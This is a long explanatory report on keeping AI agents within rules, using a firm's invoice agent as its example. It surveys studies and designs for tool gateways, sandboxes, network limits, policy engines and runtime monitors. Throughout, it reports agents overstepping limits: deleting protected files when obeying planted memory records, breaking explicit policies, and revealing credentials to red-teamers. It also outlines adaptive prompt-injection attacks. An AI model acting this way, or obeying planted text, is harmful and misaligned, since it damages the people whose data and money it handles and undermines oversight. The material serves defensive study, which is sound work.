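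The prompts in these tests never stated the rule, so the models had to infer that a legal hold forbids deletion, which makes the main experiment imperfect evidence about written rules. But Tian and colleagues also tried a customer-service task with an explicit rule against lifting a line's suspension after the contract has ended. All four models they tested broke that rule more often just after correctly lifting a different suspension than after making an unrelated permitted change.

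To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's actions. When they replaced the earlier, correct deletion with a decision to skip the file, the model became more likely to skip the forbidden file too. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect, and in every comparison it worked better than repeating the rule. When asked for a verdict before acting, most of the models labelled the forbidden item "allowed", so they had apparently misapplied the rule rather than ignored it.

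An auditor would have trouble with a case like this, since every step before the wrong payment was right. It is not clear whether larger commercial models behave the same way, because all 13 models tested had 36 billion parameters or fewer. As a remedy, the harness could print "approved" or "not approved" beside every account number it gives the model, which is easy enough to try either way.

### One policy text, two opposite effects

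Adding a rule can also make matters worse. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 200 closed incidents from a financial-sector security operations centre, the team that responds to cyberattacks on an organisation. The models had to propose a response to each incident from a catalogue of five actions. Two of these, cutting a machine off from the network and restoring it to service, required approval. Each model handled each incident once with the policy rules in its prompt and once without, which produced 800 plans, none of which were carried out.

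| Model | Plans with a violation, no rules | Plans with a violation, rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |

The wording was identical for both models. Three reruns of all 200 incidents gave much the same overall rates, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling.

An experiment with two conditions can't show what caused the difference. Both prompts marked the actions that needed approval, so the extra text mainly repeated and explained the requirement. One guess is that naming the step of restoring a machine made the model more likely to include it. That step accounts for 431 of the 466 unapproved actions in the 800 plans.

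The output format may also have contributed. The models had to return a list of actions and couldn't add conditions such as "restore the machine once someone has approved it". A model that listed the step, assuming the analyst reading the plan would seek approval, was counted as breaking the rule. This makes the 87% figure less alarming, but it doesn't explain why the same text had the opposite effect on the other model.

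The human analysts' plans for the same incidents contained no violations. However, Barbieri and colleagues reconstructed those plans from task records and, without approval logs, inferred the approvals from their own mapping rules, which weakens the comparison. None of the reconstructed plans included restoring a machine, the step behind most of the models' violations.

A firm that adds a rule should therefore run the same test tasks with and without it, and repeat the comparison when it changes models. The invoice firm has 40 test emails for rule 2 but has never run them without the rule, so it doesn't know whether the rule affected the result.

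### Text planted by an attacker

All the tests so far involved honest users. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, studied what happens when an attacker can write to an agent's memory. The agent managed files and had a tool for deleting them. Its memory held a genuine instruction to preserve a certain folder and a planted record that falsely claimed authority to order a clean-up. The system prompt did not forbid deletion. Leong tried 50 wordings of the planted record on 29 models, ten times each, and obtained 14,294 valid trials.

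The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Average rate across models |
|---|---|
| The agent asks to delete the protected folder by name | 1.21% |
| The agent asks to delete the protected folder or a folder that contains it | 12.9% |
| The agent asks to delete anything | 20.2% |

Leong had fixed the narrowest definition in advance, and an August version of the paper reported only the figure for that definition. A corrected version in October added the figures for the other two. The middle figure seems closest to what the files' owner would care about, since deleting a parent folder normally destroys everything inside it. But Leong chose that definition after seeing the data, and the deletions were only simulated. A claim that an attack "succeeds 1% of the time" is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers would have counted as a success.

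The averages also combine models with very different failure rates. By the middle definition, eight of the 29 models never failed and 13 failed in more than 5% of trials.

An explicit prohibition seems to help. In a separate test of 15 models, the system prompt gave the agent read-only access and forbade deletion. Twelve of the models never requested a deletion in 500 trials each. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 24% of its trials and accounted for 120 of the 132 failures. The planted texts in this test were new, so the results can't be attributed to the prohibition alone. A smaller experiment kept the planted text the same but changed the policy and the accompanying user request. With the prohibition in place, OpenAI's o4-mini obeyed the planted text in 40.5% of trials, down from 96%.

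In another test with a read-only prompt, the planted record contained a false claim that someone had temporarily raised the agent's permissions. GPT-4.1-mini requested the deletion in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5 in none. The deletion requests contradicted the assumption that text in the agent's memory could not change what the system prompt allowed.

Some of the zeros are weak evidence of resistance. With one arrangement of the messages, Gemini 3 Flash Preview did not delete files in any of 50 trials, even though it had proper authorisation. An agent that never uses a tool will pass any test for misuse of that tool. The test should therefore include legitimate requests, and so should the invoice firm's 40 emails.

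Results can also change even if the operator changes nothing. Under the same settings, GPT-4.1 requested the forbidden deletion in 1 of 126 trials on one of the provider's back-end systems and in 16 of 74 on another. A customer normally can't choose between them. The evidence column in a safeguards register therefore needs a date and the model's name, and the firm should repeat the test periodically.

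Leong is an independent researcher working alone and has not released the code or data, so nobody else can check these figures yet. The October version withdraws or corrects several claims in the August version, which is to Leong's credit but is also a reason to wait for replication.

### The arithmetic of repetition

A small failure rate per task can become a large one over a month. If an agent breaks a rule in a share *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the probability that it breaks the rule at least once in *N* tasks is

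1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1% and *N* is 100, the probability that the agent breaks the rule in none of the tasks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability that it breaks the rule at least once is therefore about 63%.

| Share of tasks in which the agent breaks the rule | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
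| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Suppose the invoice firm handles 1,000 invoices a month and wants the chance of any breach of rule 1 in that month to stay below 5%. The agent would have to break the rule in fewer than about 0.005% of tasks, or one in 20,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the firm would need to run about 58,000 independent test invoices without a breach, far more than its 40 test emails.

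Real tasks are rarely independent or equally difficult. Tian and colleagues point out that when some items are riskier than others, an average rate overstates the risk of repeating the same request. Suppose the agent breaks the rule in 1% of invoices on average, but all the failures come from 2% of suppliers, whose unusual layout makes it fail half the time. A randomly chosen supplier that sends 100 invoices has only about a 2% chance of causing a breach, but applying the formula to the average rate gives 63%.

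This kind of clustering does not make the firm as a whole safer. If it has 100 suppliers, two of them with the awkward layout, and each sends one invoice, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, compared with 63% without clustering. But somebody can find and fix a problem confined to two suppliers.

Asking again can also get a forbidden request granted. Tian and colleagues sent the same forbidden request ten times, each in a new session with a correct precedent in the history. The most affected model granted it at least once in about three out of four cases. A clerk who restarts the invoice agent after every refusal could get the same result without intending harm.

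Whether 63% is tolerable depends on how much harm a breach does. A clumsy reply to one complaint in every 100 would hardly matter, but sending one payment in every 100 to a fraudster could lose up to 5,000 euros each time, and the money might not be recovered.

### The case for written rules

Written rules take almost no effort to add, and a good one can greatly change a model's behaviour. Xu and Wu fixed most of the problem with outdated files by adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file. It told the agent to follow the existing code whenever code and documentation disagreed, and to report each conflict, so nobody had to find the outdated line first. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI stopped rewriting working code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs that included the sentence.

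The other advantage of written rules is that they can apply to cases their author never imagined. A programmer enforcing the same preference in software would have to list every convention in every project and write a check for each. Rule 3, on treating complaints fairly, has no such list, yet a model can make a reasonable attempt at applying it to a complaint unlike any the firm has seen.

Some models rarely or never broke rules. Twelve models had no failures in Leong's read-only test. In Wu and Gong's study, four of the five models went from more than 50 violations to fewer than 20 after the researchers added a few general rules. A firm that enforces a payment limit still benefits from stating it in the prompt, because a model given the limit will attempt fewer payments that the payment service has to reject.

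Training can strengthen compliance further. Tian and colleagues trained 12 of their 13 models on the decisions of the other one, which the precedents had hardly affected, and the 12 models' safe rates rose to nearly 100%. However, the training examples closely resembled the test, and a firm that rents its model from a vendor usually can't do this training itself.

So it makes sense to write the rules, put the relevant facts next to them and test the result. That may be all anyone can do for rule 3. Rule 1 is different because someone outside the firm would profit from defeating it.

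### An attacker who adapts

Most of these tests used a fixed set of cases, so they can miss failures that appear when an attacker rewords a refused request. In one of Leong's tests, GPT-5.5 refused a planted request in all 119 trials, but in the same session it obeyed differently worded requests for the same action in 81% to 100% of trials.

Leong also had a language model rewrite the attack after each result, without seeing the text of the defence. It took at most 50 queries to find a wording that worked every time against the best single written defence for GPT-4.1-mini. A second attempt with a different rewriting model produced text that succeeded on all 120 tasks not used in the search. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the automated attacker made 900 queries and never succeeded.

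The successful search proves that an attacker could defeat that defence on that model at the time. The unsuccessful search shows only that one attacker failed with one method and 900 queries. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the attack against Claude Sonnet 5, and a more capable model might have done better. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three types of attack, but a fourth succeeded in 69% of trials.

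The formula for repetition doesn't describe such an attacker well, because the attacker can reuse any wording that works. The failure rate against that attacker may suddenly rise from nearly zero to nearly 100%, and it can fall just as suddenly. The attack on GPT-4.1-mini no longer worked when Leong returned to it later, possibly because the provider had changed something.

An outsider has little to gain from getting the agent to break rule 3, so the average failure rate is a fair guide to how often the firm can expect it to fail. For rule 1, the firm has to ask whether any wording could get the agent to break the rule, and how many attempts a fraudster could make before somebody noticed. No number of passed tests can prove that such a wording doesn't exist, so the firm should keep rule 1 in the prompt and rely on the payment service's list of approved accounts to block payments to any other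 account.

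## Enforcing limits at the point of action

The part of the payment service that compares each account with the approved list is a reference monitor, a component that checks every requested action against a policy and allows or refuses it. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Some of them might write hostile programs, so the protection could not depend on how the programs behaved. An agent that reads strangers' emails poses much the same problem, because an email could manipulate the agent into taking harmful actions.

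Anderson set three requirements. The system must invoke the monitor for every action, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. The firm's list meets the first requirement if no payment can reach the bank by another route, and the second if the agent's credential cannot edit the list. Comparing a payment with a list is simple enough to meet the third. A learned guard can meet the first two requirements but can hardly meet the third, because nobody can analyse billions of parameters that thoroughly.

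Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described related design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change between accesses. A harness that checks the invoice agent's permissions only at start-up violates complete mediation. Least privilege gives each program and user only the permissions the job needs, which limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it.

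The trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for the enforcement to hold. For the approved list, these include the payment service, the database that stores the list, the operating system and the login that protects the list from changes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes the model from the trusted base and treats it as a possible attacker of that base, so every interface the model can reach has to withstand hostile use. The monitor can be a single program or several checkpoints, such as a tool gateway and a network proxy, as long as together they cover every action that matters for security.

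A large trusted base makes Anderson's third requirement harder to meet. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research system that manages agents roughly as an operating system manages programs. Its trusted base includes the system's own managers, the Python interpreter, the storage, the host's operating system and any person who approves a request. Switching on the graphical interface adds it and all the software packages it uses. A flaw in any of these could prevent a correct policy from being enforced.

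### One payment request, from the model to the bank

Suppose the invoice agent is about to pay a supplier 1,200 euros, and the firm has put a tool gateway between the model and the tools to check tool calls. The model outputs a request to prepare the payment. The following steps are adapted from *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes a harness that separates what a model proposes from what the surrounding application authorises.

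1. Parsing: the harness turns the model's output into a structured request with a tool name, arguments and an identification number. It rejects unknown tools and unclear arguments. For example, "1.200" means 1,200 euros in some countries and one euro twenty in others.
2. Identity: the gateway establishes from their logins which agent is making the request and for which employee.
3. Policy lookup: the gateway finds the rules that currently apply to payments.
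4. Arguments: it puts the account number into a standard form, then checks the supplier, account and amount against the rules.
5. Decision: it allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person.
6. Execution: the payment service checks the account against its own list and prepares the payment.
7. Log: the harness records the request, the decision and the outcome under the same identification number.

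None of these steps depends on why the model made the request. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) points out that an agent may request an operation because a user asked for it or because a document contained a hidden instruction, and that neither reason establishes authority to carry it out. If the model adds a note that finance approved the account by phone, the gateway ignores it.

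Identity is the step organisations most often neglect, judging by NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. Over six months, the company's AI red team, which attacks systems to test them, assessed a range of agents and kept finding the same four failings. The most common was a lack of control over who could use the agent. Several agents held one person's credentials but accepted requests from any authorised user of the internal network. The red team recommends naming the people who may use each agent and giving the agent no more permissions than the person making the request. A warehouse worker who messaged the invoice agent could then get only the ledger information they could already look up themselves.

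The systems behind the agent often cannot make this check themselves. Many agents reach their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). As *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains, an MCP server holds the credentials and carries out every call, so the ledger or the bank receives requests only from that server. Unless the server passes on the employee's identity, the bank cannot tell which employee is behind a request.

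At the decision step, Zhang's system allows an action only if the agent has a right to the resource, the action falls within the limits of the current task, a fixed policy or a person approves it, and enough of the budget remains. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. For example, a manager's approval cannot give the agent a payment right it lacks, and money left in the budget does not authorise a payment.

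Execution can also stop partway through. If the harness crashes after sending a payment request but before receiving a response, it has no record of whether the payment went through, and resending the request could pay the supplier twice. Agent libOS records the intended action before sending anything. After a crash, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not blindly repeat the request. It may request a receipt from the other system if that system supports this.

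Agentao's log should record the decision, start and end of each call that runs, and the decision for each call that is refused. Zhang adds that a log entry must never serve as permission. An entry showing that finance approved an account last month is useful to an auditor, but the gateway should check whether the approval still stands.

### Rule 1 as a default-deny policy

The firm's first rule was "Never pay a new bank account without approval." As a policy for the gateway or the payment service, together with the 5,000-euro limit, it could look like this:

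```
DEFAULT: DENY

ALLOW prepare_payment(supplier, account, amount, currency)
    WHEN caller is "invoice-agent"              # taken from the login
    AND  account is in approved_accounts(supplier)  # looked up in the list
    AND  currency is "EUR"
    AND  0 < amount <= 5000
```

The policy permits payments to accounts on the list, and its first line refuses everything else, so it needs no rule about new accounts. If a developer later gives the agent a second payment tool, such as one for standing orders, the policy blocks that tool until somebody writes a rule for it. A policy that blocked only payments to unlisted accounts through `prepare_payment` would let the agent pay anyone through the new tool.

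Each supplier has its own list because a model might otherwise treat one supplier's approval as covering another. The policy also reads the caller's identity and the approval status from sources the model cannot write to. If the policy instead checked whether an `approved` argument in the tool call was true, the model could satisfy the rule by writing "true", even though the gateway applied it every time.

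An example in *Agentao* comes close to this mistake. A customer-service agent may send a reply if the "confidence" in its tool call is at least 0.9, but the model supplies that number itself. The check runs outside the model, but its result still depends on what the model writes, so the threshold is a stated control in this report's terms.

Agentao's general procedure also has a different default from the policy above. It refuses unknown tools and certain dangerous actions, then applies the operator's rules and the presets for the current mode. If no rule matches, it allows the call unless the tool's description requires confirmation. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative, but if a developer forgets to mark a new tool as needing confirmation, the procedure could allow calls to it without asking. An operator can prevent this with a final rule that denies everything else.

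After a refusal, Agentao tells the model not to attempt the same action by other means. Progent, another research system, suggests trying other tools or arguments to finish the user's task. The first message seems safer for payments and the second more helpful for ordinary work. Both only guide the model, so the harness still has to apply the same check to the next attempt.

The policy applies to each payment separately, so it does not stop anyone from splitting a large sum into smaller payments. A limit on the daily total would need a record of the payments the agent had already made that day.

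### The tool gateway and its policy engine

A gateway works with structured information: the tool's name, its arguments and the caller's identity. A firm can write its rules directly into the gateway's code or use a policy engine, a separate program that takes a request and a set of rules and returns a decision. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) mentions two widely known engines. Open Policy Agent uses a rule language called Rego, and Amazon's Cedar has a formally verified decision procedure, meaning its developers have proved mathematically that it matches its specification. These engines suit decisions that depend on who is asking, which groups they belong to and what they want to use. The payment policy above requires this kind of decision, so the firm could write it for either engine.

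*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built specifically for agents. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on the call's arguments, so one rule might permit chat messages only to the user's own account. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model can draft the rules for each task, but ordinary software applies them.

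A gateway can only control actions that pass through it. Progent can run as a proxy in front of an agent's MCP servers, which requires no change to the agent's code but does not cover tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those too by adding a few lines of code to the agent. Palumbo and colleagues likewise make no guarantee about parts of a program that their system, FORGE, does not intercept.

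The gateway also cannot check what a tool does after it receives a call. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a malicious MCP server that claims to offer Google Maps. The agent's request for details of a place looks harmless, but the server's code contacts an unrelated address instead of Google's.

Permissions for individual calls have another limit, which matters for the firm's rule 2 on ledger data. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* found that they cannot inspect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. The gateway can verify that an email is going to a real supplier, but the body may still include a competitor's prices.

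### The operating-system sandbox

A sandbox limits what a program can do, whichever tool call started it. This addresses another problem the NVIDIA team kept finding, which is tools that let an agent run arbitrary code. Many harnesses offer a general command line because it saves building a separate tool for every job. Operators try to make it safe with a list of permitted commands or a second model that reviews each command.

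According to NVIDIA, both give limited protection. A coding agent has to install packages and run tests, and those commands run whatever code the package or test contains. A reviewing model tends to accept them because they are a normal part of the work. Removing the command line is not always enough, since an agent that can write files may be able to change a settings file that another program later runs. The red team recommends avoiding command-line tools where possible and having the operating system block writes outside a folder whose files are never run. An agent that does need commands should be limited to a short list and run them in an isolated environment.

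The firm can remove the invoice agent's command line because the agent doesn't need it. A coding agent would be of little use without one, so its sandbox matters more.

AgentBound puts each MCP server in its own container, an isolated environment with separate files and network settings. A server starts with no privileges and comes with a list of the access it needs. Within that list, the user grants access to particular folders, internet hosts and stored settings. The false maps server could reach Google's address but not the attacker's. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) also recommends limiting a server's system calls, which are its requests to the core of the operating system.

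In their own tests, Bühler and colleagues found that AgentBound added 0.6 milliseconds on average and blocked most of the threats in several malicious servers. AgentBound cannot stop misuse of access that the user has granted. For example, a server with permission to write to the invoice folder can fill it with false invoices, because a sandbox cannot distinguish them from real ones.

### The network

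The third failing was that nothing limited outgoing connections. An outgoing connection can carry data away or give an attacker direct control of the agent's machine. The NVIDIA team recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and allowing only the addresses that the agent's tasks require. For the invoice agent, these would be the mail server, the ledger, the payment service and, if the model runs elsewhere, the model's vendor.

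Where such limits were in place, the red team had to do everything through the agent. This made the attacks slower and less reliable, because the agent sometimes began to refuse and the attackers had to restart or manipulate the session. The account gives no figures for the slowdown, or for how many agents had each of the four failings. NVIDIA offers its own sandbox, OpenShell, but the advice would apply equally to other companies' products.

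Network rules usually check where data is going, not what it contains, and encryption hides the contents from a simple firewall. AgentBound looks up the IP addresses of the permitted hosts when a server starts and blocks all others. Unrelated websites can share an IP address, so permitting one may also let traffic through to another. AgentBound also installs the server's software before it turns these rules on, so they do not cover anything the software does during installation.

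### Credentials and the receiving system

The remaining failing was that the agent could read secrets. The NVIDIA team found access tokens in code repositories, settings files, command histories and environment variables. Blocking network access did not always protect them. In some cases the team could not open an outside connection but persuaded the agent to reveal its credentials in the chat, which was a permitted channel.

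The remedy is to keep long-lived secrets in a separate secrets manager, out of both the model's input and the environment in which the agent runs commands. If a task needs a credential, the agent should get a token that covers only that task and expires soon. Sometimes the agent doesn't need a credential, because FORGE can approve a web request and then add the credential itself. The model then can't reveal the bank password, even if it follows a planted instruction to do so, because it doesn't have it.

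The receiving system makes the final check. The firm's payment service has the official list of approved accounts, but it cannot check whether the supplier delivered the goods or whether the agent misread the total. The firm may also have little control over what the service can enforce. If its bank does not offer a list of permitted accounts, the firm's own gateway is the last place it can apply rule 1, so the bank credential needs better protection.

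The table compares how limits at the four places handle five things that could go wrong. Its entries are for a setup in which the gateway and the payment service both apply the policy above, the sandbox limits files and programs, and the network rules allow only the four destinations already listed.

| What happens | Tool gateway | Sandbox | Network rules | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
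| The agent asks the payment tool to pay an unlisted account | Blocks it | No effect | No effect | Blocks it |
| A script that the agent wrote sends the same request directly | No effect | Blocks it if scripts cannot run | No effect, as the destination is allowed | Blocks it |
| A malicious package sends ledger data to an unknown server | No effect | Helps if the package cannot read the data | Block it | No effect |
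| A thief uses a copied bank credential from another computer | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks payments to unlisted accounts |
| The agent emails one supplier's prices to another | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

For payments to unlisted accounts, only the payment service covers every route in the table. A gateway with the same rule is useful because it can refuse earlier, give the model a clearer explanation and record which employee made the request. The email in the last row has no effective control because the tool, the recipient and the destination are all permitted. Blocking it requires a rule based on what the agent has read.

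### Attack success, completed tasks and delay

Most published measurements of these systems come from the people who built them. Two of the systems, Progent and FORGE, have results on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does banking, chat, travel and office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. Progent also has results on Agent Security Bench, a similar set of tests. The FORGE tests also included a simpler defence, in which a model chooses the tools the user's request needs before the agent starts, and the harness withholds the rest.

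| System and benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | Maintained, according to its builders |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% and 3.9% | Comparable, according to its builders |
| FORGE, AgentDojo | 14.1% and 0.9% | 83.7% and 62.5% |
| Tool selection, AgentDojo | 14.1% and 3.1% | 83.7% and 73.4% |

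The completion figures are for runs without an attack. In the last two rows, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself reduced successful attacks from 25.2% to 14.1%.

Ranking Progent and FORGE by these numbers would be a mistake, because the test conditions must have differed. Both teams used GPT-4o as the agent, but with no defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded in one team's tests and 25.2% in the other's. GPT-4o is also an old model now. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Shi and colleagues found that 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, still a large relative reduction but from a much lower starting point.

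FORGE let through about two fewer of every 100 attacks than tool selection did, but its policy also led it to complete about 11 fewer legitimate tasks per 100. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack, tool selection would complete about 109 more tasks in every 1,000 and let through one extra attack in roughly 45,000 tasks. On those figures, many firms would choose tool selection, the simpler defence.

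The invoice firm should not rely on tool selection, because its agent needs the payment tool for nearly every task. Tool selection would leave that tool available and would not check which account the agent pays. A benchmark score averaged over banking, chat and travel tasks is weak evidence about one particular threat, and a rule about the account number matters more here.

FORGE's remaining 0.9% attack success rate includes attacks that AgentDojo counts as successful because the agent attempted forbidden calls, even though FORGE blocked them. Without those, the rate falls to 0.2%, and the attacks that remain affected only the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes the same gap in Progent, which controls tool calls but not text. It adds that Progent's guarantees depend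 heavily on correct and complete policies.

On Agent Security Bench, most of Progent's failures came from policies written by a language model. These policies allowed the attackers' tools because their names and descriptions were very similar to those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules reduced successful attacks to zero, but the people who wrote them knew more than a model would about which tools to trust.

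Both AgentDojo tests used fixed attacks. This limitation matters less for an enforced, hand-written rule about account numbers than for a rule in a prompt, because rewording an attack may change what the agent requests but not which accounts are on the list. The limitation is more serious if a model writes the policy after reading material that an attacker could have altered.

### When enforcement helps the agent finish

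An agent can sometimes finish its task even after one of its actions is blocked. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles airline and shop customers under long written policies on matters such as refunds and cancellations. They translated those policies into enforceable rules. The agents had the written policy in their prompts whether or not FORGE was running, so the comparison measures what enforcement adds to a stated control.

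| Model, airline tasks | Tasks completed with written policy only | With written policy and FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| All three | 74.7% | 81.5% |

In the shop tasks, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. The gains were largest in cases where FORGE had blocked a call. Each refusal included the reason, so the model could correct the mistake. For example, an agent about to cancel a ticket against the airline's rules gets another chance to handle the request properly.

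This benchmark suits enforcement particularly well because breaking the policy usually means failing the task. On AgentDojo, FORGE blocked many actions the user wanted because its policy required evidence that the user had asked for them. The invoice firm's account list should work more like the airline rules. If the agent misreads a digit in a supplier's account number, a refusal that states the problem could lead it to reread the invoice.

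*Before the Tool Call* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% and had no violations in runs where it was active. PCAS appears to be an earlier name for FORGE. The 93% figure is hard to reconcile with the absence of violations unless the other 7% are failures of another kind, such as unfinished tasks.

### The cost in time

The check itself takes very little time. With 32 agents running at once on the airline tasks, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Whole tasks slowed down more. On AgentDojo, the mean run time rose about 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds, while the median rose only about 6%. A minority of runs must therefore account for most of the delay, probably those in which FORGE refused an action and the agent had to call the model again before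 continuing.

An extra second or two doesn't matter for an invoice due in 30 days, but it could matter for an agent that talks to customers by phone, or for one that makes hundreds of tool calls in a session and is often refused.

### How much weight the small tests can bear

Zhang reports that Agent libOS completed all 33 test tasks, with no unauthorised effects in 119 checks and no wrongful refusals in 119. The designer chose the cases, and Zhang describes the results as applying only to the tested configuration. The results are good evidence that the software works as intended in situations its designer thought of. Even if the checks had been a random sample of real use, the result would still be compatible with an unauthorised effect in up to about 2.5% of cases.

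*Agentao* has no quantitative evaluation, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. Its three worked examples explain the design but do not measure how often it stops a forbidden action or how much it slows an agent down.

An attack rate can also be low for reasons unrelated to the control. In its tests with live models, *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* found that a model may never attempt the action in a planted instruction. The gateway then has nothing to block, so the test measures the model's behaviour. The firm can avoid this by sending the forbidden payment request directly to the payment service, as it did with its one-euro test.

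### What happens when nobody writes a rule

A system's default settings determine what an agent can do until someone changes them, and many deployments probably stay close to the defaults. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how agents and tools exchange messages, but leaves safety to the application and its engineers. Bühler and colleagues report that MCP servers typically run directly on the host with few or no restrictions, and that many inherit the privileges of the agent that starts them. One directory listed more than 6,000 such servers in September 2025. A firm that connects its agent to a few of them without adding safeguards is running them without a sandbox.

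| System | What happens if no rule covers the action |
|---|---|
| MCP without additions | The server can do whatever its operating-system account permits |
| Agentao | The call runs, unless the tool's description requires confirmation |
| FORGE | The operator's chosen default applies |
| Progent | Progent blocks the call |
| AgentBound | The server has no access to the resource |

The last four are add-ons that somebody has to install. Even once installed, their protection can depend on one setting. When a task needs more permissions than Progent first granted, the operator can set it to refuse them all, ask a person, or accept every request. Progent's main tests accepted every request, to imitate a careless user, and the results were still good. But the guarantee that an agent cannot gain permissions without approval means little if approval is automatic.

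The same applies to products with built-in enforcement. Claude Code's harness, for example, cannot apply a permission rule that nobody wrote. The firm's safeguards register should therefore record the setting in use as well as the name of the feature, so that someone can test the control. An entry could read "sandbox: on, no outgoing connections except these four" instead of "sandbox: available", which only describes the product.

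## Rules that depend on what the agent has read or done

None of the per-action checks stops the invoice agent from looking up one supplier's prices and then emailing them to another, because neither step breaks a rule. To stop the leak, a gateway would have to record the lookup and take that record into account when it checks the email.

Taking away one of the permissions would also work, as the three-capability test suggests, but then the agent couldn't do its job.

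### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for rules that take earlier steps into account. They call the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task its path. Before each new step, a policy engine outside the agent evaluates every policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, including registered details such as its owner and purpose. P is the path so far, s\* is the proposed action, and Σ is a record the organisation keeps across all its agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same four inputs later gets the same result.

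One of the paper's example policies fits the invoice agent. Suppose the firm rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 4 and gives supplier prices a 3. The policy scores any outgoing email by taking the highest rating of any data the agent has accessed and dividing it by 4. An email scores 0 at the start of a task and 0.75 after the agent has read prices. The engine only has to store the highest rating, not the whole path. The organisation then chooses which scores allow the action, which pause it for approval and which block it.

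Σ matters when a violation involves more than one agent. A bank might separate its advisory agent, which knows about pending deals, from its trading agent. If the advisory agent delegates a task to the trading agent, each may stay within its own permissions, and only a shared record would show that information about the deals could have reached the trading agent.

Kaptein and colleagues present static permissions as a special case in which the function depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. Many gateways also check arguments such as the account number, but a rule that checks only the current call still ignores the path the agent took to reach it. The paper contradicts itself on prompts. The abstract lists them as another special case, while a later section calls prompting "not a case at all". The later section is right, because a prompt does not evaluate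 the action the model proposes.

The probabilities are the weak part of the scheme. The engine combines several policies with the formula

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

Ten policies that each return 5% therefore produce a combined score of 40%. This is the chance of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, and two policies that react to the same ledger lookup would count one concern twice. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated such scores against real violations at scale, so a score of 0.75 indicates how serious the concern is, not how likely a breach is. They expect most policies to give a plain yes or no, which avoids the problem. The paper contains no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind.

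### What a monitor can guarantee

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a violation. The monitor sees the steps so far. It does not know what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that an enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

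- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. One example is "Never email one supplier after reading another's prices." Basin (2012) gives access rules based on history as another example.

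"Answer every complaint" is not a safety property. An agent can still answer a complaint however long it has ignored it, so there is no step at which the rule has definitely been broken. If the monitor stopped the agent, the complaint would never be answered. Schneider's example is a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until it has delivered the service, but the seller can respond by doing nothing.

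Adding a deadline to a rule does not let the monitor ensure that the agent does what is required. "Pay each invoice within 30 days" is violated at a definite moment, but halting the agent does not stop time from passing. The monitor could enforce "take no more than 20 steps before replying" by halting the agent after the twentieth step, but the agent would then have obeyed the rule without replying to the complaint. A monitor that can also act, for instance by sending a holding reply itself, can do more than Schneider's.

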